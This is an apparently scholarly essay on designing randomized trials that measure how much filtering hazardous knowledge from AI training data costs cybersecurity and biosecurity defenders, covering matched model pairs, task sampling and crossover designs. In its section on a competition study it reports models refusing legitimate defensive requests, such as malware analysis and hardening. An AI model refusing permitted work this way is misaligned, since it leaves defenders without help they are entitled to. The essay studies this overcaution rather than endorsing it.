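The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience to investigate two alerts with or without AI. One alert was about unauthorized access to cloud storage and the other about failed logins. Half the participants used a product from Dropzone AI, and the others used standard monitoring tools, which Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) identifies as AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel. The AI group was 22% more accurate and 45% faster on the first alert, and 29% more accurate and 61% faster on the second. Dropzone supported the study and is a corporate member of the alliance, which states that the company had no influence over the content.

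Reports from the group without AI became 27% less detailed over the study, while the AI group's reports stayed as detailed as before. The alliance interprets this as resistance to fatigue. If so, a defender trial with a single short task could miss part of an assistant's value, because people would finish before they got tired.

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, by Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, most of them at Google, reports a study of incident summaries involving 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by AI alone omitted important details in 35% of cases and contained factual errors in 42%. Participants preferred summaries written by a person and the AI together to purely human ones in 77% of cases. Analysts who know the incident can evidently correct much of what an assistant gets wrong, but it is less clear that they could supply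 a fact that neither they nor the assistant knew.

Analysts rely partly on knowledge that would not appear in any model's training data. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers joined a university's security operations center, watched the analysts work and built an AI assistant around their routine. To decide whether an alert mattered, the analysts had to know the organization's systems, users and recurring false alarms. Filtering does not affect this local knowledge, so a trial that leaves it out may exaggerate how much defenders depend on the facts stored in a model.

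### METR's trials with software developers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied software developers doing their real work. For its first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 bugs and features they planned to work on. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, so every developer worked under both conditions.

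Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The researchers think the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with them contributed to the slowdown, and warn against applying the result to other settings.

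The developers did not notice that they were slower. They expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24% before they started, and still believed afterward that it had shortened them by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

Microsoft's novices misjudged their speed too. On average they thought Copilot had saved them 38 minutes, but the group without it took only about 5 minutes longer. Edelman and colleagues explain that this comparison is not entirely fair because many people without Copilot gave up early. *Selected Copilot Experiments* (Edelman, 2024) describes a trial of ordinary office tasks in which participants thought they had saved 36 minutes but had saved 12.

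When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent still estimated that AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of the value AI added, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Asking defenders how much a filtered assistant slows them down would therefore be a poor substitute for timing them, since they might blame the filter for unrelated delays or overlook delays it caused.

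The slowdown found in 2025 probably no longer holds. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part before now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new recruits finished them 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the developers who expected most from AI were the least willing to take part.

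Some developers refused to join if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed admitted holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks that prohibited it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made their hours hard to count.

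Fewer people should refuse to join a defender trial, since everyone would have an assistant. But if defenders chose their own tasks and knew they might get the filtered assistant, they could hold back the tasks most likely to need the missing knowledge, and the trial would underestimate the harm from filtering. Researchers can prevent this by assigning the tasks themselves, one of the changes METR is considering for its own work.

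### Implications for a defender trial

Professionals can complete realistic security work in a few hours. Bono and Xu told participants to expect about two hours, and participants in the trial of sign-in rules were asked for up to an hour and a half. The 48 people in the reverse-engineering study averaged a little over two hours each, 109 hours in total. Sessions this short are far more practical than Active Site's eight weeks in a laboratory, but they cannot show whether defenders learn over time to work around an assistant's gaps.

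The choice of tasks can largely determine the result. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were "closely linked to Copilot's capabilities" and that real work would fit the tool less well. A trial of filtered assistants could exaggerate the harm to defenders' work if every task depended on a fact that the filter had removed, or miss the harm if no task did.

The tools available to the comparison group matter just as much. In Bono and Xu's trial, a quarter of the control group said afterwards that they had used other AI tools, mostly ChatGPT. The reported gains are therefore relative to a mix of people using no AI and people using other AI. That comparison is sensible for a company deciding whether to buy Copilot, but a defender trial would have to block those other tools to prevent contamination.

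All these trials compare AI with no AI or with less AI. The research on attackers does the same. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial with 157 participants, measures how much access to AI helps people with limited skills. None of these studies varies the assistant's knowledge while keeping everything else about it the same.

These trials therefore cannot set even a rough upper limit on the loss from filtering. Much of Copilot's benefit came from finding and summarizing information in an organization's own records, such as sign-in logs, and a filtered assistant could probably do that equally well. But if the filtered assistant misled defenders, as the false verdicts did in the phishing trial, the loss could exceed the whole gain these trials measured.

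Bono's phishing trial isolated one part of an assistant. Participants in two arms received the same emails in the same order, but only those in one arm saw the assistant's verdicts and explanations. A trial of hazard filtering with defenders needs a similarly narrow comparison.

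## Building two assistants that differ only in hazardous knowledge

A defender trial needs a matched pair of assistants that differ only in hazardous knowledge. Buying one assistant from a company that filters its training data and another from a company that does not would be easier, but the result would be close to useless, because commercial models also differ in size, the rest of their training data, how their developers taught them to converse and what they refuse. Nobody appears to have published a matched pair good enough to give to professionals.

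### Why an assistant fails to help

Suppose a security engineer asks how a piece of malware survives a restart. A filtered assistant may lack information about the technique and guess. An assistant with strict safeguards may have the information but refuse to explain it. A weak assistant may describe the technique correctly but misread the code she pasted in. All three failures waste her time, but filtering causes only the first.

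Researchers can often find out why an assistant failed a question by adding the missing fact to it. An assistant that only lacked the fact should now answer correctly, while one that refuses will probably refuse again and a weak one will still make mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that models with circuit breaking, unlike their filtered models, often failed even when given the answer. Circuit breaking is a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects.

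Refusals alone can deprive defenders of a good deal of help. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of these requests, all of which were legitimate. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. Refusals were most common when students wanted to secure a system's settings (43.8%) or analyze malware (34.3%). No model refused a request to analyze logs.

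The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students explained that they were authorized, for example by mentioning the defending team, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. When the researchers removed the statement from the requests that had it, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

The percentages are probably too high because Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching replies for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 replies, this method counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. The 2.72 ratio also compares different requests, and those that mention exploits may ask for riskier things. The models date from 2024.

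The more important limitation for a defender trial is that counting only refusals means that every other reply passes as help, even a fluent but wrong explanation of a piece of malware. A filtered model could therefore refuse nothing and still be useless on the subject. The results also do not cover how much time the students lost to refusals, or whether they found the answer elsewhere.

The study shows how misleading a comparison of products could be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. A trial that gave one arm Claude and the other Llama would have started with a threefold difference in refusals, regardless of how much hazardous knowledge each model contained.

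Both assistants in a defender trial therefore need the same rules about refusing, and those rules should be loose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that safeguards can lower measured performance through refusals or harmless but unhelpful replies. It suggests special access to models without safeguards for studies of what AI can do at most. A defender trial has an additional reason to ask for such access. If the full-knowledge assistant refuses to share what it knows, it helps no more than the filtered one, and the trial will underestimate the loss. (Uneven refusals could also reveal to participants which assistant they have.)

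### Training twin models

The most direct way to get a matched pair is to train two models from scratch that differ only in their training text. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models.

The researchers made filtered copies of one body of text, using the word list and classifier described earlier. All the models had the same architecture and were trained on 550 billion tokens, first 500 billion of web text and then 50 billion with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. Filtering shortened the text, so a little of it was used twice to reach the same total. Otherwise the filtered models would have had less training in every subject. In the milder version, the researchers also replaced the documents deleted from the last stage with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved. This kept the share of scientific writing about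 the same.

The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On the biothreat questions, they scored no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered and unfiltered models therefore differ in almost exactly the way a defender trial needs.

Two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered are still not perfectly matched. The filtered model spends the training time it saves on other subjects, and may become slightly better at them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, two models trained without biology articles predicted text on general subjects a little better than the model trained on everything. In a trial, this improvement would make filtering appear to harm defenders' work slightly less than the lost knowledge alone would, although a developer with a fixed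 budget would see the same small benefit.

The two assistants will also differ by chance, because training runs that start from different random weights produce different models even on the same text. Recruiting more defenders does not reduce this difference, since everyone in an arm uses the same model. Training several pairs would help, but one large pair is already very expensive.

### Training one model with removable parts

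A single training run can also produce both assistants, if the hazardous knowledge collects in a part of the model that the developer can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes one such method, selective gradient masking. For each batch of text, the training program calculates a small correction, called a gradient, for every weight. The researchers reserved a small part of each layer of a 254-million-parameter model for biology and trained the model on English Wikipedia. For biology articles, they applied the corrections only to the reserved part. For some articles on other subjects, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero, which removed much of the model's knowledge of biology.

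Masking reduced computing efficiency by about 5%. To compare it with a broad filter, the team also trained a model without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment, and that model was noticeably worse at all four. Masking removed more knowledge of biology than the filter did, but preserved more knowledge of the other three subjects.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once, using a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). In their most realistic test, the researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each of these four subjects had its own module, a small group of extra neurons in every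 layer.

During training, the model processed virology text using its general weights and the virology module together. Every batch of this text updated the module, but only about half of the batches updated the general weights. General text always updated the general weights. In about one in five batches of general text, the researchers also switched on a random module so that the general weights would work equally well with or without it. After training, they could keep or delete each module, which gave 16 possible versions of one model.

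Roland and colleagues judged these versions by how well they predicted text. Their measure, the compute ratio, compares each version with an ordinary model trained on everything. If the ordinary model needed s of its S training steps to predict virology text as well as the version being tested, then

compute ratio = s / S.

A ratio of 1 means the version matches the ordinary model, and 0.5 means it is only as good as the ordinary model was halfway through training.

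On a collection of children's stories sorted by topic, GRAM's ratio averaged 0.95 on the topics it was supposed to keep, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM's ratio was 0.61 and the filtered models' was 0.65. GRAM evidently imitates filtering well, but the ratio is a weak measure of knowledge. A model can score above 0.6 on a subject it has never studied, because much of any text is ordinary grammar and vocabulary. A public health laboratory needs to know whether its assistant can identify a dangerous mutation, which a text-prediction score does not measure.

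The researchers then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between versions with and without the removed knowledge widened as the models grew. The results for the two largest sizes are less certain because they come from single training runs. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did better on the virology it was meant to keep than expected from the trend.

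A developer that already has a filtered model could use a simpler method, which Roland and colleagues also tested. They trained an adapter, a small set of add-on weights, on the hazardous text and attached it to a filtered model. For a single subject, this worked about as well as GRAM. It did worse when they combined several adapters, but a defender trial in one field needs only one.

Either method could bias a trial. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that models may use material they learn late less effectively than material they read from the start. A full-knowledge assistant made with an adapter could therefore be weaker than an unfiltered one, and the trial would underestimate how much defenders lose from filtering. GRAM could lead a trial to overestimate that loss, because real filters miss some hazardous text, and a GRAM model with its module removed may know less than the filtered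 models defenders would actually get. When the researchers removed the subject labels from half of the training text, separately filtered models learned from the unlabeled hazardous text and still reached a ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, while GRAM reached only 0.60.

### The existing pairs are too weak

None of these pairs is ready for professional use. O'Brien and colleagues skipped instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests and hold a conversation. They also stopped training soon after the unfiltered model passed 50% on the standard biothreat test, and they acknowledge that their models cannot compete with other open models of similar size. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning would preserve the separation between a GRAM model's modules. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production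 model and is unsure whether it ever will.

A weak model is a problem for the trial because filtering cannot make an assistant less helpful if it was no help to begin with. Professionals used to current commercial assistants would probably ignore both versions of a 5-billion-parameter model. The trial would then find no difference between the arms, and a careless reader could take this as evidence that filtering is harmless.

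*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes an experiment that comes closer to producing a pair of working assistants. The researchers trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters with and without medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They gave the largest models the same conversational training, asked them common health questions and had another AI model grade the answers. Filtering made the answers much less accurate, especially when it removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. It caused no major drop in performance on ordinary requests.

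Some of the filtered models' answers were fluent but false. One listed dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. Lee and colleagues had found similar confident errors after unlearning. But other answers were repetitive nonsense that no professional would trust, so it is hard to know how a much larger filtered model would fail.

The same experiments show that identical refusal training can produce different refusal rates in filtered and unfiltered models. The researchers trained each model to refuse medical questions, using the same examples. A model trained without medical words refused about twice as many of these questions as the unfiltered model. A model trained without medical documents refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

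Results from small models are also hard to extrapolate. The largest model trained without medical words predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and this handicap grew with model size. This suggests that filtering could make a frontier model less useful to its users than a small pair would show. But Roland and colleagues point out that larger filtered models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A very large filtered model might be good enough for many defensive tasks. Maiwald and colleagues consider it an open question whether such trends hold for models trained on biological sequences.

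A convincing trial probably needs a company with a frontier model to build the two assistants. In the meantime, researchers could train the public Deep Ignorance models to follow instructions and use them to rehearse the trial. The rehearsal would test the procedures but reveal little about how much filtering hinders defenders' work.

### Checks before the trial starts

Whichever method produces the pair, researchers should check it before the first participant logs in.

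- General ability: the two assistants should perform equally well on work far from the filtered subject, such as writing, statistics and reading long documents. A small test can easily miss a real difference, so researchers should decide in advance how large a gap they would tolerate and test enough to rule out a larger one.
- The knowledge gap: the full-knowledge assistant should know the removed material and the filtered one should not. Multiple-choice tests can mislead here. On the standard biothreat test, always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, so O'Brien and colleagues kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not all guess from the answer options alone. Researchers should also ask both assistants for the specific facts that the trial's tasks require.
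- Later training: both assistants should go through the same instruction tuning, with examples that do not teach the filtered one what the filter removed. Researchers should repeat the ability, knowledge and refusal tests afterwards.
- Interface: the screen, hidden instructions, attached tools and limits on length should be the same. So should the speed of replies, because a slower assistant would make its users look less efficient.
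- Version: both assistants should stay frozen throughout. Asking them the same set of questions at the start and end of the trial would reveal an unannounced change.

The tests are worth repeating after instruction tuning because later training may erase the difference between filtered and unfiltered models. This largely happened in an experiment reported in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), but the researchers had filtered out writing about AI and were measuring misaligned behaviour, so the result may not apply to factual knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models further on Wikipedia text, the models' scores on the biothreat questions did not recover.

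*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations not yet tested in practice, also advises researchers to fix model versions. It warns that reports of such trials often omit the exact version, prompts, settings and interface. Without these details, nobody can repeat the trial after the company retires the model. The guidelines recommend treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration, here one filter applied to one model.

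Researchers should not try to equalize the two assistants on subjects close to the filtered one. If a filter for dangerous virology also weakens an assistant's knowledge of ordinary virology, the two assistants will score differently on tests of that subject. Defenders who use filtered models will face the same weakness, so the trial should include it when estimating how much filtering hinders their work. Researchers should still report the size of the difference, because a more precise filter might avoid it.

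### Adding web search to the design

Most assistants can now search the web, which might make up for much of what a filter removes. But the test in which O'Brien and colleagues supplied the relevant abstract was easier than a real search. A language model had written the test's 1,000 questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them with the abstract.

A two-by-two design can measure how much web search helps. Across its four arms, the assistant has either full or filtered knowledge, with or without web search. Participants in every arm can still use an ordinary search engine themselves, so the search comparison varies only whether the assistant can search. The figures below are invented to show how to read the results.

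| Average minutes per task | Assistant cannot search | Assistant can search |
|---|---|---|
| Full-knowledge assistant | 75 | 70 |
| Filtered assistant | 90 | 76 |
| Time lost to filtering | 15 | 6 |

In this example, filtering slows defenders by 15 minutes when the assistant cannot search and by 6 when it can, so search makes up for 9 of the 15 minutes. If the slowdown were the same in both columns, search would be useful in general but would not replace the missing knowledge. Without the two arms on the left, researchers who found a small slowdown would not know whether defenders rarely needed the removed material or search had supplied it.

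The two columns also apply to different workplaces. A security team that runs an open-weight model on an isolated network cannot let it search the web, while most public health analysts probably can. If researchers can run only two of these arms, they should usually choose the two with search, because that is how most people use assistants. Estimating the 9-minute difference reliably would take many more participants than estimating either loss.

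A variation would replace web search with the restricted database of dual-use knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for trusted users. Researchers could give everyone the same filtered assistant and connect it to the database in only one arm. They could do this with a frontier model today, without training anything, provided that the model lacks the knowledge. This would measure how much defenders gain from the database. They would probably gain more from an assistant that had learned the material, but the database might be more practical for a company to offer.

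### Adding an arm without AI

A loss of 6 minutes is hard to judge without knowing how much time the assistant saves in the first place. A fifth arm, with ordinary internet access but no AI, supplies this comparison. With K, F and I again standing for the average results with the full-knowledge assistant, the filtered assistant and the internet alone,

share of benefit lost = (K − F) / (K − I).

If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, 70 with the full-knowledge assistant and 76 with the filtered one, the share is (70 − 76) / (70 − 100) = 6/30, or 20%. With filtering, defenders lose 6 of the 30 minutes that the full-knowledge assistant saves. The same formula works for scores, where higher is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

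A share of 0% means filtering removes none of the assistant's benefit, and 100% means the filtered assistant is no better than none. The share can exceed 100% if the filtered assistant misleads people. In the earlier example, the assistant raised scores by 10 points with full knowledge and lowered them by 3 when filtered, so the share lost is 130%.

The share of the time saving lost to filtering makes tasks of different lengths easier to compare, but it becomes unstable when the full-knowledge assistant saves little time. Suppose filtering adds 6 minutes to a task, and the estimate of the time the full-knowledge assistant saves could be off by 8 minutes in either direction. If the estimate is 30 minutes, the true saving is between 22 and 38 minutes, and the share lost is between 16% and 27%. If the estimate is 10 minutes, the true saving is between 2 and 18 minutes, and the share lost is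 between 33% and 300%. If the estimate is 5 minutes, the range includes zero, so the share has no meaningful value.

The full-knowledge assistant could easily turn out not to help. In METR's first trial, AI made experienced developers slower, so there was no benefit to lose. Researchers should therefore report the loss from filtering in minutes or points as the main result, and give the share of the benefit lost only where the full-knowledge assistant clearly helps.

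### Why not give vetted defenders the full version?

Developers could spare vetted defenders the effects of filtering by giving them the full-knowledge assistant, but only if that version exists, and Anthropic considers a second frontier training run too expensive. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same weights, and Roland and colleagues suggest deleting dual-use modules before such a release.

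Even where a full version exists, many defenders may not have access to it. Checking a person's identity and need takes time, which is scarce during an outbreak or an intrusion, and is probably easier for staff of large institutions than for a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software. The students in the cyber defense competition found that telling the assistant who they were was no substitute. The trial recruits vetted defenders because some will receive hazardous knowledge, but its results matter most for people who do the same work without special access.

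The results would also help a company decide whether to offer a full-knowledge assistant, which costs money to build and which someone could steal or misuse. If AI saves defenders 30 minutes and filtering takes away only 1 of them, the company has little reason to take that risk, but the case for offering the assistant is much stronger if filtering takes away 20.

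## Choosing tasks that represent defensive work

The choice of tasks can largely determine the result of a defender trial, so before writing tasks, researchers need to know how defenders spend their time. A security engineer may spend Monday taking apart a new piece of malware and the rest of the week on false alarms, access requests and reports.

### Sampling from real work

People who invent tasks for a trial of hazard filtering will naturally think of hazardous ones. Sampling tasks from a list of what the job involves reduces this bias, though it is slower. In cybersecurity, the US standards agency NIST maintains such a list, the NICE framework. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) counts 962 task statements, along with 693 statements of knowledge and 556 of skill. *NICE Framework v2.2.0*, which compiles part of the framework, covers seven protective roles, including incident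 response, threat analysis and vulnerability analysis. For its newest role, which deals with supply chain risks, NIST also links tasks to the knowledge they require, which would help researchers work out which tasks a filter might affect.

A list of duties does not show how many hours each one takes. The US Department of Defense's *511 Cyber Defense Analyst Career Pathway* marks each task as "core" or "additional". Writing daily summaries of network activity is core, while checking intrusion alerts against network traffic is additional. A trial limited to core tasks would leave out checking alerts, even though that probably depends more on knowing how attacks work than writing summaries does.

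Supervisors can estimate how many hours their teams spend on each task. Researchers should ask them about particular weeks, because "What did your team do last week?" is easier to answer accurately than "How much of the job is malware analysis?" They should also ask when each rare task last came up and what happened if someone got it wrong. Researchers can then take the cases from work records. For the phishing trial, Bono started with 93 randomly chosen emails that Microsoft employees had reported, and experts established that 11 were malicious.

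*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate procedure, which OpenAI used to build a test of AI models on professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into tasks, each with a request, any files needed and a finished product. They matched the tasks to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Other experts rated how difficult and representative each task was and how long it would take. Each task went through an average of five human reviews.

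Biosecurity researchers could also start from O\*NET, which covers jobs such as bioinformatics scientist. But most bioinformatics has nothing to do with dangerous pathogens, so they would have to get much of the detail from interviews with public health laboratories, biosafety officers and companies that make DNA to order.

Researchers can also draw tasks from records of what defenders already ask AI. For *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), Singh, Tariq and colleagues collected 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts sent to an assistant over ten months. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, 31% of the queries were about understanding, analyzing or writing commands and 22% were about writing or editing text. However, people stop asking questions that an assistant refuses or answers badly, so the tasks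 most relevant to filtering may rarely appear in such records.

### Three classes of task

Once researchers have a list of tasks, they can sort it by how much each task depends on what the filter removed:

- Removed-knowledge tasks require facts that the filter deleted.
- Borderline tasks require knowledge of a neighbouring subject, which the filter may have damaged.
- Control tasks are unrelated to the filtered subject, so the two arms should do equally well on them.

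*Beyond Data Filtering* made a similar division, testing models separately on biology, related subjects and general knowledge. Removing only the biology articles also made a model slightly worse at predicting text on the related subjects. Borderline tasks are therefore worth including, even if filtering reduces performance on each only slightly.

Researchers should sort the tasks before the trial, when they check which required facts each assistant can supply. A task belongs in the removed-knowledge class if the full-knowledge assistant reliably supplies an essential fact and the filtered one does not. Tasks near the border with ordinary biology are harder to classify. O'Brien and colleagues had 24,453 papers containing stand-ins for hazardous knowledge and 66,360 on general biology, but the general collection left out papers that mentioned the hazardous topics, and borderline tasks draw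 on papers of that kind.

The table suggests how some common tasks might be sorted. The actual class would depend on the filter.

| Task | What the participant receives and produces | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Triage an alert | An alert and the related logs; a decision on whether it is a real intrusion | Control, if the answer lies in the organization's own records |
| Explain a suspicious script | A script found on an employee's laptop; an account of what it does | Removed-knowledge, if the filter covered the technique |
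| Rank patches | 20 known vulnerabilities and a list of the company's systems; an order for repairs | Borderline |
| Write a detection rule | A description of an attack and sample logs; a rule that catches it without many false alarms | Removed-knowledge |
| Review a flagged DNA order | An order that screening software stopped and the customer's explanation; a decision to approve, query or refuse it | Removed-knowledge |
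| Assess a biosafety plan | A laboratory's plan for an experiment; a list of missing precautions | Borderline |
| Investigate an outbreak report | A list of cases and the virus's genetic sequence; a likely source and next steps | Control for counting cases, removed-knowledge for interpreting mutations |

Each of these job titles can cover very different tasks. *Cyber Defense Incident Responder*, a job description from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes collecting malware and using it to limit the damage from an attack. Collecting the file may require no hazardous knowledge, but working out what it does may require a lot. Researchers should therefore sort specific cases rather than whole duties.

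Control tasks, which don't require the removed knowledge, help test whether filtering caused a difference between the groups. If people with the full-knowledge assistant finish unrelated paperwork 10% faster, the assistants probably differ in more than hazardous knowledge, or the groups differ by chance. A 10% gap on tasks that require the removed knowledge would then be hard to attribute to filtering.

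Sorting tasks after the trial, by whether each participant turned out to need the missing fact, could undo the benefit of random assignment. Defenders reach the same answer in different ways. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, some analysts began with the outside address behind an alert and others with the affected computer. The assistant may also influence which approach they take, so the participants sorted into the same group could differ between arms.

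### How the mix of tasks sets the answer

The average loss is the sum of the losses on each class of task, each weighted by the share of working hours spent on that class. Suppose filtering has the following effects (the numbers are invented).

| Class | Share of hours | Extra time due to filtering | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed-knowledge | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Borderline | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
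| Control | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| All work | 100% | | 4.5% |

In a 40-hour week, these defenders lose 1.8 hours, or 4.5%. A trial that used only removed-knowledge tasks would report a loss of 30%, and one that gave each class of task equal weight would report about 12%. Both figures would be correct for the work they cover, but they would overstate the loss across the whole job.

Researchers can include a larger share of removed-knowledge tasks in the trial than defenders face in real work, measure each class of task separately, and then weight the results by the real shares of hours. If the trial matched the real proportions, professionals would spend 60% of their expensive time on tasks where nobody expects a difference. Bono did something similar, raising the share of malicious emails from about 12% to 20% and then using the results for each kind of email to calculate performance at the original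 rate.

The shares of hours therefore matter as much as the trial results. If removed-knowledge tasks fill 5% of the week, with control work taking up the difference, the average loss in the example falls to 3%. If they fill 20%, it rises to 7.5%. The shares also vary between jobs. A malware specialist who spends 60% of her time on removed-knowledge tasks and 30% on borderline ones would lose 19.5%, more than four times the average. Separate results for each role would be more useful to employers than a single figure for all defenders.

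### When a rare task matters more

Weighting tasks by hours suits questions about productivity, but it can hide a serious loss of protection. For example, a DNA company might review 1,000 flagged orders a year, two of which are dangerous. If reviewers wrongly approved 5% of dangerous orders with a full-knowledge assistant and 20% with a filtered one, the company would approve a dangerous order about once every two and a half years with the filtered assistant, instead of once every ten. Yet the share of all orders judged correctly would fall by only 0.03 percentage points.

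A trial can estimate the change in the error rate, but not how much harm a wrongly approved order would do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to consider how critical the task is when interpreting an effect, and to decide in advance how large an effect would matter in practice. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested asking subject experts and decision-makers before a study how well its tasks represent the real activity. A defender trial should report the error rate for critical tasks separately, even if those tasks take few hours.

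Random sampling will seldom produce such cases. In this example, a random sample of 93 flagged orders would probably contain no dangerous ones. Researchers would have to adapt past incidents or write new cases with experts, then hide them among ordinary ones. Reviewers who see a dangerous order in every session will be more suspicious than they are at work, which could make both assistants look safer than they are. But a reviewer in a real company can often ask a colleague for a second opinion, so testing reviewers individually could exaggerate the danger.

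### Piloting and difficulty

A trial can miss the effect of filtering if nearly everyone fails its tasks (a floor effect), as in Active Site's laboratory, or if nearly everyone succeeds (a ceiling effect).

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to put a gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. Four people with ChatGPT and three without it finished within two attempts. The researchers had helped people who got stuck, so the task was probably harder than it looks from these results, but they still concluded that it was too easy to measure what AI adds.

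Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend making easy tasks harder with time limits, missing ingredients or mislabeled samples. A defender trial could reasonably impose a deadline, since real incidents have them, but other obstacles might make the tasks less like the job. If professionals nearly always complete a typical task correctly with the filtered assistant, that result shows that filtering does little harm to their accuracy on that task. Dropping every easy task would make the job look harder than it is and probably exaggerate the harm from filtering.

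*Principles and Guidelines* recommends piloting the whole procedure on people who will not take part in the main trial. Having them think aloud shows whether they understand the instructions, and their results show whether a task is too easy or too hard. According to Paskov and colleagues, piloting with AI agents might also expose fragile task designs and unintended shortcuts, but it cannot show how hard a human professional will find a task.

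Researchers should choose tasks by their difficulty in the pilot and ignore how much the assistants' results differed. Pilots are small, so some tasks will show a large difference by chance. Keeping only those tasks would fill the trial with cases that seemed to favour the full-knowledge assistant, and the remaining tasks would no longer represent the work they were sampled from.

### Matched versions and familiar answers

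A crossover design, in which each participant uses both assistants, needs at least two versions of every task. Researchers can build both versions from the same outline, for example by using two scripts of similar length that steal passwords in different ways. One version will probably still be harder. Researchers can cancel out that difference by having half the participants use the filtered assistant on version A and the unfiltered one on version B, while the other half do the reverse. Suppose version B takes 10 minutes longer than version A and filtering adds 6 minutes. The filtered assistant will then appear 4 minutes faster in the first half and 16 minutes slower in the second, which averages to the true 6-minute delay.

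| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Full-knowledge: 60 minutes | Filtered: 76 minutes |
| Group 2 | Filtered: 66 minutes | Full-knowledge: 70 minutes |

Filtering appears to add 16 minutes if we look only at Group 1, and to save 4 if we look only at Group 2. Averaged over both versions, the times are 65 minutes with full knowledge and 71 with filtering, so the correct estimate is that filtering adds 6 minutes. Half of each group should start with version B, because people may speed up with practice or slow down as they tire.

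The two versions must also depend on different facts. If both scripts use the same obscure trick, a participant who learns it from the full-knowledge assistant in the morning will still know it when she uses the filtered one in the afternoon. The filtered assistant would then look better than it is. Randomizing the order does not solve this problem, because participants who use the filtered assistant first gain no such advantage in their second session.

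Tasks with published answers can also distort the results. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a public set of test problems on malware analysis and threat intelligence, would be a convenient source of tasks, but a model may have seen the problems during training. The filter may have removed the published analysis of a well-known attack from the filtered assistant's training data, while the full-knowledge assistant can recall the conclusion without working anything out. The measured loss would then include the advantage of having seen the answer. Participants who remember the attack would instead reduce the measured loss, because they need neither assistant.

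New material avoids much of the problem of memorized answers. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes 83 professional tasks, some with financial records and environmental data dated 2026. But if a defender trial used an attack method discovered after both models were trained, neither assistant would know it, and the trial might find no loss from filtering. The best tasks combine a new case with established knowledge, such as an unpublished script that uses a documented technique. Researchers can check for memorized answers by giving the full-knowledge assistant the case with its crucial evidence removed. If it still answers correctly, they should replace the case. They can also ask participants afterwards whether they recognized any of the material.

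### Realism, long projects and delegated work

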